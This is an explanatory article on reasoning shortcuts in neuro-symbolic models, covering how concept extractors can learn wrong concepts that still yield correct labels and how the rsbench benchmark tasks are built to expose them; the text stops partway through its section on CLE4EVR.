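# Benchmarks for concept quality and reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models

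## Neuro-symbolic models, their concepts and reasoning shortcuts

A neuro-symbolic model is a machine-learning system that combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network, or concept extractor, turns raw input such as an image into concepts, which are named, discrete properties like "digit 3" or "red light". An inference layer then applies the rules to the concepts and outputs a label, the answer to the task. In most such models, people write the rules, also called the knowledge, before training starts. These models are attractive because their decisions can comply with traffic law or arithmetic from the outset, and because people can inspect the concepts to see why a model made a decision.

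This only works if the concepts mean what their names suggest. A model can satisfy every rule and get its labels right while its concepts stand for something else, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. For some years researchers largely took it for granted that concepts would have their intended meanings. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) disputes what it describes as the consensus of the time, that the knowledge would force the network to learn good concepts and that the training run was at fault when it did not.

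### From two images to a sum

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the label is the sum of the digits.

Suppose the input is an image of a 3 next to an image of a 5. The concept extractor, an ordinary image classifier, outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9 for each image. It might give the first image 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", and the second image 0.8 for "5" and 0.2 for "6". The inference layer multiplies the two probabilities for each pair of digits, then adds the products for pairs that have the same sum. The sum 8 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 9 gets 0.18 (from 3 and 6), 13 gets 0.08 and 14 gets 0.02, so the model outputs 8.

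The training set consists of image pairs labelled with their sums, but not with the individual digits, so there is no label saying that the first image shows a 3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct sum, here −log 0.72, and gradient descent adjusts the classifier to raise that probability. But nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, and any of them satisfies the label. The gradient with respect to the probability that the first image is a 3 is proportional to the probability that the second is a 5. If the classifier had initially favoured 2 and 6, training on the same label would have strengthened those predictions instead.

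This kind of variable sits between the input and the label, and statisticians call it latent because the training data never include its value. Manhaeve and colleagues considered this an advantage because nobody has to label individual digits, and the resulting digit classifier works on multi-digit sums without further training. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) write in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, that the usual reason for training on labels alone is that annotating every concept in every image is expensive.

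### The main families of model

DeepProbLog is a programming language for models like the one above. It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. Where the concepts c fix the label y, the model computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the knowledge yields y.

The sum can include exponentially many combinations of concepts, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications. A label that contradicts the rules gets probability zero.

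The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns the same sum into a penalty. In the version relevant here, a network predicts both the concepts and the label, and training adds −log Σ p(c | x) to its ordinary loss, where the sum is over the concept combinations that agree with the correct label. After training, the network outputs the label without using the rules, so its answers on new data may violate them.

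*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each "and", "or" and "for all" becomes arithmetic on those degrees, which makes a whole rule differentiable. *LTNtorch* (2024), which documents a software version, offers three standard fuzzy logics for this arithmetic: product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz. Under product logic, if A has degree 0.9 and B has degree 0.8, "A and B" has degree 0.72. Training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy the rules. At test time the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that fits them best.

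Abductive learning searches the combinations of concepts that would yield the correct label for the one closest to the current prediction. It then trains the extractor on that combination as though it were an annotation.

Concept bottleneck models differ more from the rest because they learn the inference layer from data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one model to predict arthritis severity from knee x-rays, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs as concepts, and another to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes. They trained on annotated concepts and measured concept accuracy and task accuracy separately. With that much annotation, the models learned the concepts well, and the average error on bird attributes was about 3%. One of their training schemes puts a weight, λ, on concept errors, and as λ approaches zero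 the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is not tied to the named concepts. A model that learns its rules with little annotation can get both the rules and the concepts wrong, which researchers call a joint reasoning shortcut.

### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the definition on which later work builds. It starts from an account of how the data arise. Behind every input lie ground-truth concepts G, which the training data do not show. They determine the label through the knowledge. Together with matters of style, such as handwriting, they also determine the image. The model predicts its own concepts C from the input X. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p(C | X) that meets both of these conditions:

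- it attains the highest log-likelihood on the training labels that any setting of the model's parameters could attain;
- it does not match the true distribution, p*(G | X).

A single concept value that the model systematically gets wrong is enough to count as a reasoning shortcut, and the definition does not rank shortcuts by severity.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define reasoning shortcuts in terms of the concept map α, the function from true concept values to predicted ones. The intended solution is the identity. A shortcut is any other map that the extractor can realise and that gives the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data. This definition is slightly wider because it includes models that predict the concepts correctly for every training image but get them wrong for combinations absent from training.

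The overview gives the example of a digit-sum task with two training items: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A classifier that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, but misreads every digit.

A self-driving car can also make correct decisions from wrong concepts. Suppose the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. A faulty extractor reports "red light" whenever the camera shows either one, and never reports "pedestrian". The car still makes the correct decision every time. But suppose the same extractor is installed in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. The extractor would report a pedestrian as a red light, and the rules would allow the ambulance to keep driving in an emergency.

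| In the scene | Faulty extractor reports | Car, with either extractor | Ambulance in an emergency, correct concepts | Ambulance in an emergency, faulty concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | red light | stop | stop | **go** |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian in both scenes that contain one. The fault causes some problems even before the transfer. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the model's explanation is a red light that is not there. An engineer who checks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" will find that it holds, but only because the extractor never detects a pedestrian.

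According to the overview, reasoning shortcuts do no harm when people only need accurate labels that comply with the rules, on data like the training data. They matter once somebody reads the concepts or reuses them elsewhere.

### The four causes

In a 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four features of the learning problem: the knowledge, the support of the training data, the loss and the architecture of the extractor. They count the possible shortcuts of a task with a formula that includes all four.

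Shortcuts can occur only when the rules in the model's knowledge give several combinations of concepts the same label. For example, with two yes/no concepts, the rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ gives each of the four combinations a different label, so a model that predicts all four labels correctly must have the right concepts. Under the rule Y = C₁ or C₂, three of the four combinations give the label 1, and a model can swap them and still predict every label correctly.

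The **support** is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. If the digit-sum task above also included a pair of 5s with the label 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the label 8, a classifier that reads each image separately would have to read 5 as 5 to get the 10. That would determine the 4 (from the sum 9), the 3 (from the sum 8) and then the 2, so no shortcut would remain. More data does not always remove shortcuts. If the label is the parity of three bits, each label fits four combinations, and a model that always flips the first two bits gets every label right even when the training set contains all eight combinations.

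**Loss.** The likelihood of the labels does not measure how much of the image the concepts preserve. In the two-item task, a map that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, 3 as 1, and 4 as 5 also gives the correct sums. If the loss includes a penalty for failing to rebuild the image from the concepts, this map does badly, because the concept "4" would have to turn back into a 2 for some images and a 5 for others. The earlier shortcut keeps the four digits distinct, so the penalty does not remove it.

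In the digit-addition task, a network that sees both images at once can swap the two digits and still get every sum right. A classifier that handles each image separately cannot do this. If such a classifier is trained on all hundred pairs of digits, the task has no shortcuts, because two equal digits d have the sum 2d and no other pair of equal digits has that sum. The task is a well-known example of shortcuts, but they arise only when benchmark makers remove some of the pairs or when the network reads the images jointly.

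Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks share the same deterministic shortcuts when the concepts determine the label. In a deterministic shortcut, the extractor puts all its probability on one combination of concepts, and the three methods treat such an extractor alike. Switching between them therefore does not remove these shortcuts. Training may still reach the intended solution, which is always among the optima, but which optimum a given run reaches has to be tested by experiment.

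### Failures that look similar

An underfitted model also has bad concepts, but its labels are bad too, and longer training or more examples should improve both. The likelihood condition in the definition excludes this case. Training seldom reaches the exact maximum, so experimenters have to accept models that come close. In one of their tests, Marconato and colleagues accepted models with a likelihood of at least 0.95. When a benchmarked model has mediocre labels and poor concepts, it can be hard to tell how much of the error comes from a shortcut and how much from underfitting.

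The better-known shortcuts in machine learning concern the input. A classifier may rely on a watermark, background pixels or text in the corner of an x-ray because these happen to correlate with the label in the training data. Accuracy on similar data hides this failure too, but data in which the watermark no longer correlates with the label will reveal the problem and help to correct it. This remedy does not work for the parity task, which has no accidental correlation to remove and whose shortcuts persist even with complete data. An input-level shortcut can also occur in a model whose concepts are good.

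Ordinary concept noise consists of scattered errors, whereas a reasoning shortcut makes systematic errors that still produce the correct label under the rules. If a classifier mistakes one sloppy 4 for a 9, it computes 4 + 5 as 14 and gets the label wrong. Some rules tolerate such errors, as when a car overlooks a pedestrian at a red light but stops anyway. Annotations can also be noisy, so a correct extractor can score badly against them. Koh and colleagues found the bird attributes noisy enough that they replaced individual annotations with a majority vote per species, so that if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them.

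### Why label accuracy cannot detect a shortcut

The label depends on the input only through the concepts and the rules. If the concept map α sends each true combination to one that yields the same label, the model gives the same output as a model with perfect concepts on every example. In their short paper of March 2023, Marconato and colleagues note that with noise-free data, every optimal solution gives probability 1 to the correct label of each training example, so the likelihood cannot be used to distinguish the true concepts from the false ones. A held-out test set does not help as long as it contains the same combinations of concepts under the same rules. Distinguishing them requires either a record of the true concepts or a test in which the confused concepts lead to different labels, as they do in the ambulance example.

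## Which concepts count as correct

To create a record of the true concepts, somebody must decide which properties to include and what value each input has for each property. Every score for concept quality compares a model's predictions with such a record, so errors in the record cause errors in the score.

### The factors behind the data

The standard answer is the one behind the definition of a reasoning shortcut: the true concepts are the hidden factors that gave rise to the image and the label, and a correct extractor matches their distribution. Marconato and colleagues took this approach from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causes behind observed data. Their 2023 analysis makes two assumptions:

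- invertibility: the concepts g and the style s produce the image through a function x = f(g, s) that has an inverse, so the image fixes the concepts;
- determinism: the rules assign exactly one label, y = β(g), to each combination of concepts.

Invertibility allows theorists to describe an extractor by a concept map. If two combinations of concepts could produce the same image, no extractor could tell them apart, so none could achieve the identity map.

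This account suits rendered scenes better than photographs, because a photograph isn't generated from a list of concepts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues therefore start from the image and define a true extractor that assigns each input a distribution over concepts. They also state a completeness condition, under which the label depends on the input only through the concepts. A driving task that left stop signs off its list of concepts would violate this condition, because two scenes with identical concepts could need different labels.

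### An object hidden from view

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks that admit shortcuts. In one task, CLE4EVR, the images show rendered 3D objects, and by default an image is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. A setting controls whether objects may hide one another.

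Suppose a red cube completely hides a second cube, which is equally likely to be red or blue. An extractor that gives each colour a probability of one half is correct. But the benchmark stores only the colour that the program gave the cube, so a score based on the extractor's most probable value will count it as wrong about half the time. Identical images will also sometimes be labelled positive and sometimes negative. Some of the measured error therefore comes from information missing from the image.

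SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving task in rsbench, avoids this by placing objects so that the car's camera can see every concept on the list.

### Two permitted actions

The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" allows both stopping and going when the road is clear. In the version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues analysed in 2023, the inference layer divides the probability equally among all labels the rules allow.

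Suppose a car must stop at red, must go at green and may do either at amber, and that drivers stop at half of all amber lights. An extractor that recognises the three colours fits these data as well as possible. So does one that labels every amber light red or green with probability 0.5 each, because it also predicts "stop" half the time. An extractor that always labels amber red, or always green, fits badly. Anyone who checked only the maps that assign one definite colour to each light would therefore wrongly conclude that the task has no shortcuts.

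Marconato and colleagues prove the general result that, without determinism, some optimal solutions may not be mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may even be the only optima. For example, suppose drivers stop at 70% of amber lights, but the inference layer divides the probability equally between stopping and going. A model that correctly identifies an amber light then gives "stop" a probability of only 0.5. Training instead favours the wrong concepts, amber with probability 0.6 and red with 0.4, because they give "stop" the observed probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7.

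BDD-OIA, a driving task built on real dashcam images, labels each scene with all the permitted actions. The label has a yes or no for each of forward, stop, left and right, so a scene in which the car may drive on or turn right still has a single correct label. Rules can also fail by allowing no label at all. The rules printed by Bortolotti and colleagues require "forward" at a green light and "stop" if there is an obstacle, but "stop" excludes "forward". No label satisfies them when the light is green and there is an obstacle in the road, so a program that applies these rules needs to give either "forward" or "stop" priority.

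The literature is inconsistent about whether BDD-OIA meets the two assumptions. According to the 2026 overview, it does. But Bortolotti and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the overview, say that their program for counting shortcuts, which requires both assumptions, covers every rsbench task except BDD-OIA. Excluding it seems safer, because a van can hide a pedestrian in a street photograph. People also annotated both the concepts and the actions, so applying the rules to the annotated concepts may not produce the annotated actions.

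### Where the recorded values come from

In synthetic tasks, the ground truth is known by construction. The digit tasks take each digit's label from MNIST, so they inherit any labeling errors. For SDD-OIA, a program samples the permitted actions, then concepts that lead to them, then individual objects, and finally renders the scene. The labels match exactly what the program put into the scene, but they may include things that are hard to see at 469 × 387 pixels. Synthetic concepts are also narrower than their names. SDD-OIA's list of external models contains only one car, so a good score for "car" there is weak evidence about cars in general.

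Human annotators marked the actions and 21 yes/no concepts in every BDD-OIA image, including about 16,000 training images. The dataset's makers took the images from BDD-100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, and selected complicated scenes in which several actions are possible.

Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that these annotations were poor for left turns. In a large set of images, annotators had marked the concepts needed to permit the turn as absent. All the versions of DeepProbLog that the researchers trained then predicted those concepts as absent. Concept supervision helped with the other actions but not with left turns, because the labels for those concepts were wrong.

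Missing annotations also lower a correct model's score. Suppose 100 images show a left-turn lane and the annotators marked it in only 40 of them. Measured against the annotations, an extractor that finds all 100 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 57%, while an extractor that reproduces the annotators' omissions scores 100%.

How much this matters for the whole dataset is unclear. When Marconato and colleagues trained an extractor directly on all the concept annotations, it reached a mean concept F1 of only 60.3% on the test set. Noise, rare concepts and difficult images could all have lowered the score. A model that scores near 60% on BDD-OIA therefore does about as well as full supervision did in their experiment, so the missing 40 points are not a measure of reasoning shortcuts.

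The rsbench documentation contains little warning of this. In the datasheet, Bortolotti and colleagues answer "No" to the question of whether the data contain errors, noise or redundancies. Their table of concept frequencies for BDD-OIA gives counts of 5,255 for riders and 233 for cars. These counts are implausible for dashcam images, which suggests that some names and counts are mismatched.

A pretrained vision model could annotate concepts much more cheaply than people can, although no task in rsbench takes its ground truth from one. The main risk is that the annotating model and the tested model make the same errors. If both label cyclists as pedestrians, their labels will match and the score will be high.

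The risk is greatest when the annotations depend on the tested model. Abductive learning, for example, derives its training targets by searching for a combination of concepts that yields the correct label, starting from the extractor's predictions. An extractor with a reasoning shortcut already predicts such a combination, so the search returns it unchanged. If evaluators used these targets as ground truth, the extractor would get a perfect score despite the shortcut.

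### How finely to divide the concepts

Whether a model has a shortcut depends partly on which concepts the benchmark's makers chose. BDD-OIA has separate concepts for cars, people, riders and other obstacles, although the correct decision is to stop for any of them. A model that labels every rider as a person still makes the right decisions, but it has a reasoning shortcut. If the makers had used the single concept "obstacle", the same model's concepts would be perfect.

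Which vocabulary is right depends on how the concepts will be used. The finer one is worth the extra effort if a later task requires distinguishing riders from people, as the ambulance task requires distinguishing red lights from pedestrians.

The number of values per concept can also vary between versions of a task. Bortolotti and colleagues describe CLE4EVR as having ten shapes and ten colours. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) gives the public default as three shapes and two colours. Random guessing would get about half the colours right with two options but only a tenth with ten, so concept accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

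### A redundant concept in BDD-OIA

One of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, "road clear", adds no information under the public rules. Xu checked all 2²⁰ combinations of the other 20 concepts and reports that "road clear" is true exactly when "car", "person", "rider" and "other obstacle" are all false. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the result is plausible because Marconato and colleagues had already given "road clear if and only if there is no obstacle" as one of the rules in 2023. Anyone can repeat the check on the public code. The program accepts any combination of the other 20 concepts, but some combinations are impossible on a real street. For example, Bortolotti and colleagues note that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once.

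The usual concept score for BDD-OIA is the average of 21 separate F1 scores, and the redundant concept counts as much as any other. If the other 20 have an average score of m and "road clear" has a score of s, the overall average is

m + (s − m)/21.

With m = 0.50, a perfect score on "road clear" raises the average to 0.524, and a score of zero lowers it to 0.476. This shift is too small to explain a difference of ten or twenty points between models, but it can change the order of two models with similar scores.

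The extra concept can help or hurt a model's score, depending on the kind of mistake. A model that confuses riders with people can still get "road clear" right, which makes the confusion look milder in the average. If a model overlooks the only car in a scene and therefore calls the road clear, it gets two concepts wrong through one oversight.

The redundancy could also help measure annotation noise. Where annotators marked an image as both "road clear" and "car", at least one mark conflicts with the rules' definition. The share of such images would be a lower bound on how often the annotations depart from the rules.

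### Whether a consistent renaming is an error

Suppose a model calls every 3 a "5" and every 5 a "3". It distinguishes the digits perfectly, and only the names are wrong.

If people wrote the rules in advance, this swap is an error, because the rules give the names their meaning. Addition exposes the swap as soon as the training data include a pair of 3s, since the model would compute 10 instead of 6. Other rules don't, as in an example from Bortolotti and colleagues where the label is whether two binary digits differ. A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right, but it would fail if somebody added a rule that applies only when the first digit is 1.

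A network that swaps the left and right digits still adds correctly, but with the same concepts it would compute 7 − 2 as 2 − 7. Programmers are likely to miss such problems, according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what the programmer intended.

A model may also rename concepts inconsistently. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to predict the parity of four binary digits, with a separate network for each position. Over five runs, label accuracy averaged 99% and concept accuracy 51%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Swapping 0 and 1 preserves parity only at an even number of positions, so a run with accurate labels should have a concept accuracy near 0%, 50% or 100%. The narrow spread around 51% suggests that the networks swapped the names at two positions in each run and kept them at the other two. In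 that case, "1" has opposite meanings in different positions, so no single translation of the names corrects the output.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, whose framework Xu extends, group shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling under which every solution of the rules remains a solution. Xu treats such shortcuts as the same failure. Any solution other than the intended one still counts as a shortcut, even if it only renames the intended concepts. The grouping depends on which relabellings it allows. The original definition uses one shared set of values, but colours, shapes and materials in CLE4EVR form different sets. Relabelling failed to account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions when Xu padded these sets to a common size, and 0% when each attribute had its own relabelling.

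For models that learn their rules, it is an open question whether swapped concept names count as errors. The argument for accepting them is that no written rule refers to the names. A model that swaps 3 and 5 can learn an addition table with the same swap and still add every pair of digits correctly. Its "3" is then only an index for one of the network's outputs, which a person can rename later without retraining. Renaming cannot fix a model that reads both 2 and 5 as "4", because the model has lost the distinction between them. On this view, evaluators should match the model's names to the true ones before scoring.

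The argument against accepting swapped concept names is that people use the names. A doctor who reads "bone spurs" in an explanation will look for bone spurs. A developer who combines the extractor with hand-written rules will run into the same problem as with fixed knowledge. Matching the names to the concepts also requires some annotated concepts, and developers train on labels alone to avoid that expense. If developers did annotate some concepts for training, those names are already fixed, and swapping them contradicts the training data.

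A swap is therefore harmless if the extractor is used only with its learned rules and nobody reads the concepts. For any other use, a score computed after matching overstates concept quality unless the people who deploy the model do the same matching first.

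## How benchmark tasks are built to admit shortcuts

A test for reasoning shortcuts needs four things:

- concept annotations, at least for the test data;
- explicit rules that lead from the concepts to the label;
- a proof that some wrong concepts fit every training label;
- a further test set on which those wrong concepts lead to wrong labels.

The proof is necessary because some tasks permit only good concepts, and a high concept score on such a task is no evidence that the model would avoid a shortcut where one exists. The further test set, or out-of-distribution split, contains concept combinations or rules absent from training. It shows how much wrong concepts hurt performance when conditions change.

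Earlier datasets met only some of these needs. CUB-200, the dataset of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, has annotated attributes but no rules for deriving a species from them. Without such rules, nobody can work out which wrong attributes would still give the right species.

CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered scenes of geometric objects, has rules, and Xu took its class definitions from a public file. But its makers built in the better-known kind of shortcut, which lies in the input, such as a colour that coincides with one class during training. Bortolotti and colleagues add that models trained on CLEVR-Hans or its predecessor CLEVR typically receive the true value of every concept, which hides whether shortcuts would arise without those values. They also list other reasoning datasets, including Visual Sudoku and the driving dataset ROAD-R, that in their current form do not allow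 a systematic study of shortcuts.

The rsbench suite has eight tasks. Five come with a program that generates new data from a configuration file. In most of these, the user specifies the concepts, the rule and the concept combinations that may occur in training, and the program can put the remaining combinations in the out-of-distribution split.

| Task | Input | Label | Training | Validation | Test | Out-of-distribution |
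|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNMath | row of digits | results of several equations | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| MNAdd-Half | two digits from 0 to 4 | sum | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | two even or two odd digits | sum | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 |
| MNLogic | row of zeros and ones | whether a formula holds | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Kand-Logic | three images of three shapes each | whether the images share a pattern | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none supplied |
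| CLE4EVR | rendered 3D objects | whether two objects match | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice |
| BDD-OIA | dashcam image | permitted actions | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | none |
| SDD-OIA | rendered traffic scene | permitted actions | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

Users can choose the sizes for MNMath and MNLogic too. The table gives those that Bortolotti and colleagues used in their experiments.

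### Digit sums with missing pairs

The simplest way to create shortcuts is to leave concept combinations out of the training data. MNAdd-Half and MNAdd-EvenOdd do this with the digit-sum task, in which the concepts are the two digits and the rule is addition. A single network that reads each digit separately would have no shortcut if it were trained on all hundred pairs, so both tasks leave out most of them.

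Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, list the pairs that remain. MNAdd-Half has four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the model to read 0 correctly, and the second then forces it to read 1 correctly. The other two sums allow more than one reading of 2, 3 and 4. If the model reads 2 as 3, it can still get both sums right by reading 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 (3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6). If it reads 2 as 4, it must read 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. These are the only two shortcuts for a model that can output only digits from 0 to 4. With all ten digits available, it could also read 2 as 0, 1 or 5, for a total of five shortcuts.

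The sizes of the splits suggest that both orders of each pair occur in training, and that the out-of-distribution split has 60 images for each of the other 18 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 4. Every shortcut fails on all of these pairs except 1 + 1, where it succeeds because the model reads 1 correctly. For example, a model that reads 2 as 3 computes 2 + 2 as 6. The split therefore reveals shortcuts very well, and Marconato and colleagues found label accuracy barely above zero on it.

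Their concept scores also fit this account. A model with any of the five shortcuts reads only 0 and 1 correctly. These make up 6 of every 14 digits in the training pairs, or 43%, which is about the concept accuracy they measured.

### A wrong reading of all ten digits

MNAdd-EvenOdd has eight training sums, four with even digits and four with odd ones:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
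- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

To find the shortcuts by hand, let t be the digit the model reads when it sees a 6. The first three sums then require it to read 0 as 6 − t, 2 as 8 − t, and 4 as 10 − t. Given that reading of 4, the fourth sum requires it to read 8 as 12 − (10 − t), which is t + 2. All five readings are digits from 0 to 9 only if t is from 1 to 6. The intended solution is t = 6, so there are five wrong ways to read the even digits.

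The odd digits work in the same way. If the model reads 1 as s, it must read 5 as 6 − s, 9 as 10 − s, 3 as s + 2 and 7 as 8 − s. Here too, s can be any digit from 1 to 6, and s = 1 is correct. No training pair mixes even and odd digits, so t and s can be chosen independently, which gives 36 solutions, including the intended one. Marconato and colleagues report 49 shortcuts because they also allow t and s to be 0, but the model would then have to read a 4 or a 9 as "10", which is not a digit.

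The choice t = 1 and s = 6 gets every digit wrong. The model adds 5 to each digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from each of the others:

| Training pair | Model reads | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 7 and 3 | 10 |
| 4 and 6 | 9 and 1 | 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 9 and 3 | 12 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 7 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 9 | 6 and 4 | 10 |
| 3 and 9 | 8 and 4 | 12 |

The shortcut works because every training pair combines a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more, so the two errors cancel. The model also keeps all ten digits distinct, so penalizing poor image reconstruction would not remove the shortcut.

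The out-of-distribution split contains the pairs that are missing from training. Its 5,040 images are consistent with 60 images for each of the 84 remaining ordered pairs. In 50 of these pairs, both digits are below 5 or neither is, and the model's answer is off by 10 (for example, it computes 0 + 1 as 11). The other 34 pairs combine a low digit with a high one, like the training pairs, and the model gets their sums right. It would therefore score about 40% on labels in this split while misreading every digit.

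Researchers can also use MNAdd-EvenOdd to study how a model's concepts change as it learns a new task, by training the model on the even digits first and the odd digits later.

### Systems of equations

MNMath extends the digit-sum task to several equations at once. The input is a row of handwritten digits, the concepts are their values, and the label lists the results of the equations. Users choose the number of digits, the operations and the training combinations.

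Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which four digits, c₁ to c₄, produce two results, 2c₁ + c₂ and c₃ + c₄. For the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4, the results are 6 and 7. If this is the only training item and one network reads all the digits, the first equation forces it to read 2 correctly, because three times its reading must be 6. The second equation only requires that the readings of 3 and 4 add up to 7. A model can therefore read 3 as 4 and 4 as 3, and it will then compute 2 + 4 as 5.

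Extra equations can thus remove shortcuts as well as create them, and a user who writes a new system has to check which has happened. An experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Its input has eight digits and its label has two yes/no parts: whether the first two digits have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth have the same product as the last two. They write that a model can solve the task by reading every digit as 4. But both sides of every equation would then be equal, so the model would accept them all and get the false ones wrong. Their generator stops with an error if all the sampled labels are the same, so the training data should include false equations.

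This task would have no shortcuts if the data contained every combination and one network read all the digits. Equations such as 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 force the readings of successive digits to be evenly spaced. Ten evenly spaced readings between 0 and 9 must run either upwards from 0 or downwards from 9, unless they are all the same, which the false equations exclude. The products then rule out the downward order, because the true equation 0 × 1 = 0 × 2 would become 9 × 8 = 9 × 7, which is false. A training set of 1,000 examples covers few of the 100 million combinations, so some shortcuts may survive, but the form of the equations is not enough to establish this without counting them.

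### Random formulas

MNLogic creates shortcuts through the logical formula that determines the label. The input is a row of handwritten zeros and ones, each of which stands for a true or false statement, and the label is whether the formula holds. Users can supply a formula or have a script generate one at random. They set the number of digits, the number of clauses and the length of each clause. A clause joins digits or their negations with "or", and the formula requires all the clauses to hold.

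For example, the formula might be (c₁ or c₂) and (c₁ or not c₂). This formula is true exactly when c₁ is true, so the label doesn't depend on c₂. A model with a separate network for each position can therefore misread the second digit and still predict every label correctly. If one network reads both positions, it has to learn the digits correctly for the first position, which removes the shortcut. The generator rejects clauses that are always true or always false, but a formula made from the remaining clauses can still be independent of a digit, as this one is.

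Xu generated 36 such formulas with a program modelled on the MNLogic recipe and, for each formula, compared all pairs of concept combinations that satisfy it. For an average of 94.55% of the pairs, no renaming of 0 and 1 that the formula allows would turn one combination into the other. Random clauses thus tend to allow mistakes that go beyond swapped names.

Without a custom formula, the generator uses exclusive or, so the label is the parity of the digits. As the earlier parity examples showed, shortcuts remain under this rule even when the training data are complete. Bortolotti and colleagues mark MNLogic's default rule as not ambiguous in this sense in their overview of the tasks, but their own count for three digits contradicts this.

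In their experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues put 80% of the data in the ordinary splits and 20% in the out-of-distribution split. If the out-of-distribution split for parity consists of unseen combinations under the same rule, it can't reveal a model that swaps 0 and 1 at two positions, because that model still gets every answer right. Revealing this shortcut requires a different rule, as in the test on their conference poster, where a model trained on exclusive or has to apply "and". A model that has swapped the digits reads two zeros as two ones and answers "true" instead of "false".

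### Shapes and colours

Kand-Logic is named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. In the supplied data, each input has three small images, each containing three geometric figures. The concepts are the shape of each figure (square, triangle or circle) and its colour (red, yellow or blue).

The figures in an image can all have the same colour, all have different colours, or include exactly two with the same colour. Shapes can follow the same three patterns. An input is positive if all of its images have the same colour pattern or all have the same shape pattern. In the negative examples, the first two images share a pattern that the third does not have.

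This rule does not refer to any particular colour or shape, so a model can call red "blue" and blue "red" and still predict the correct label. It can also swap colour with shape. Given an image of a red square, a red triangle and a red circle, such a model would report three figures of the same shape in three colours. The label stays correct because the model makes the same swap in every image and the rule treats colour and shape alike. There are six ways to rename the colours, six ways to rename the shapes, and two ways to assign the attributes. Together these give at least 72 solutions, 71 of which are shortcuts that would remain even with complete data.

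For the same reason, testing on new combinations under the old rule cannot reveal these shortcuts. The task comes without an out-of-distribution split, but users can generate one with a rule that names a value, such as "every image contains a red figure". A model that reports squares as red would give the wrong answer for an image with a blue square and nothing red.

A small change to the rule can remove a shortcut. Xu analyses a different rule under the name Kandinsky, in which two figures in an image must match in both colour and shape, and the third must have a different shape. Because this rule treats colour and shape differently, it blocks the shortcut of swapping them, which the previous rule allowed. For example, two red squares and a red circle satisfy the rule, but a model that swaps colour and shape would classify all three figures as the same shape and reject the image.

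The images are simple, but Marconato and colleagues found in 2024 that their model had trouble processing a whole image at once, so they cut out the nine figures, rescaled them and gave them to the network one at a time. This makes the task easier to learn, but the model does not have to find the figures itself.

### CLE4EVR and its many versions

CLE4EVR uses both missing combinations and a rule with symmetries. Its concepts are the colour, shape, material and size of each object in a rendered scene of 320 × 240 pixels. The paper's default rule tests whether any two objects have the same colour and shape.

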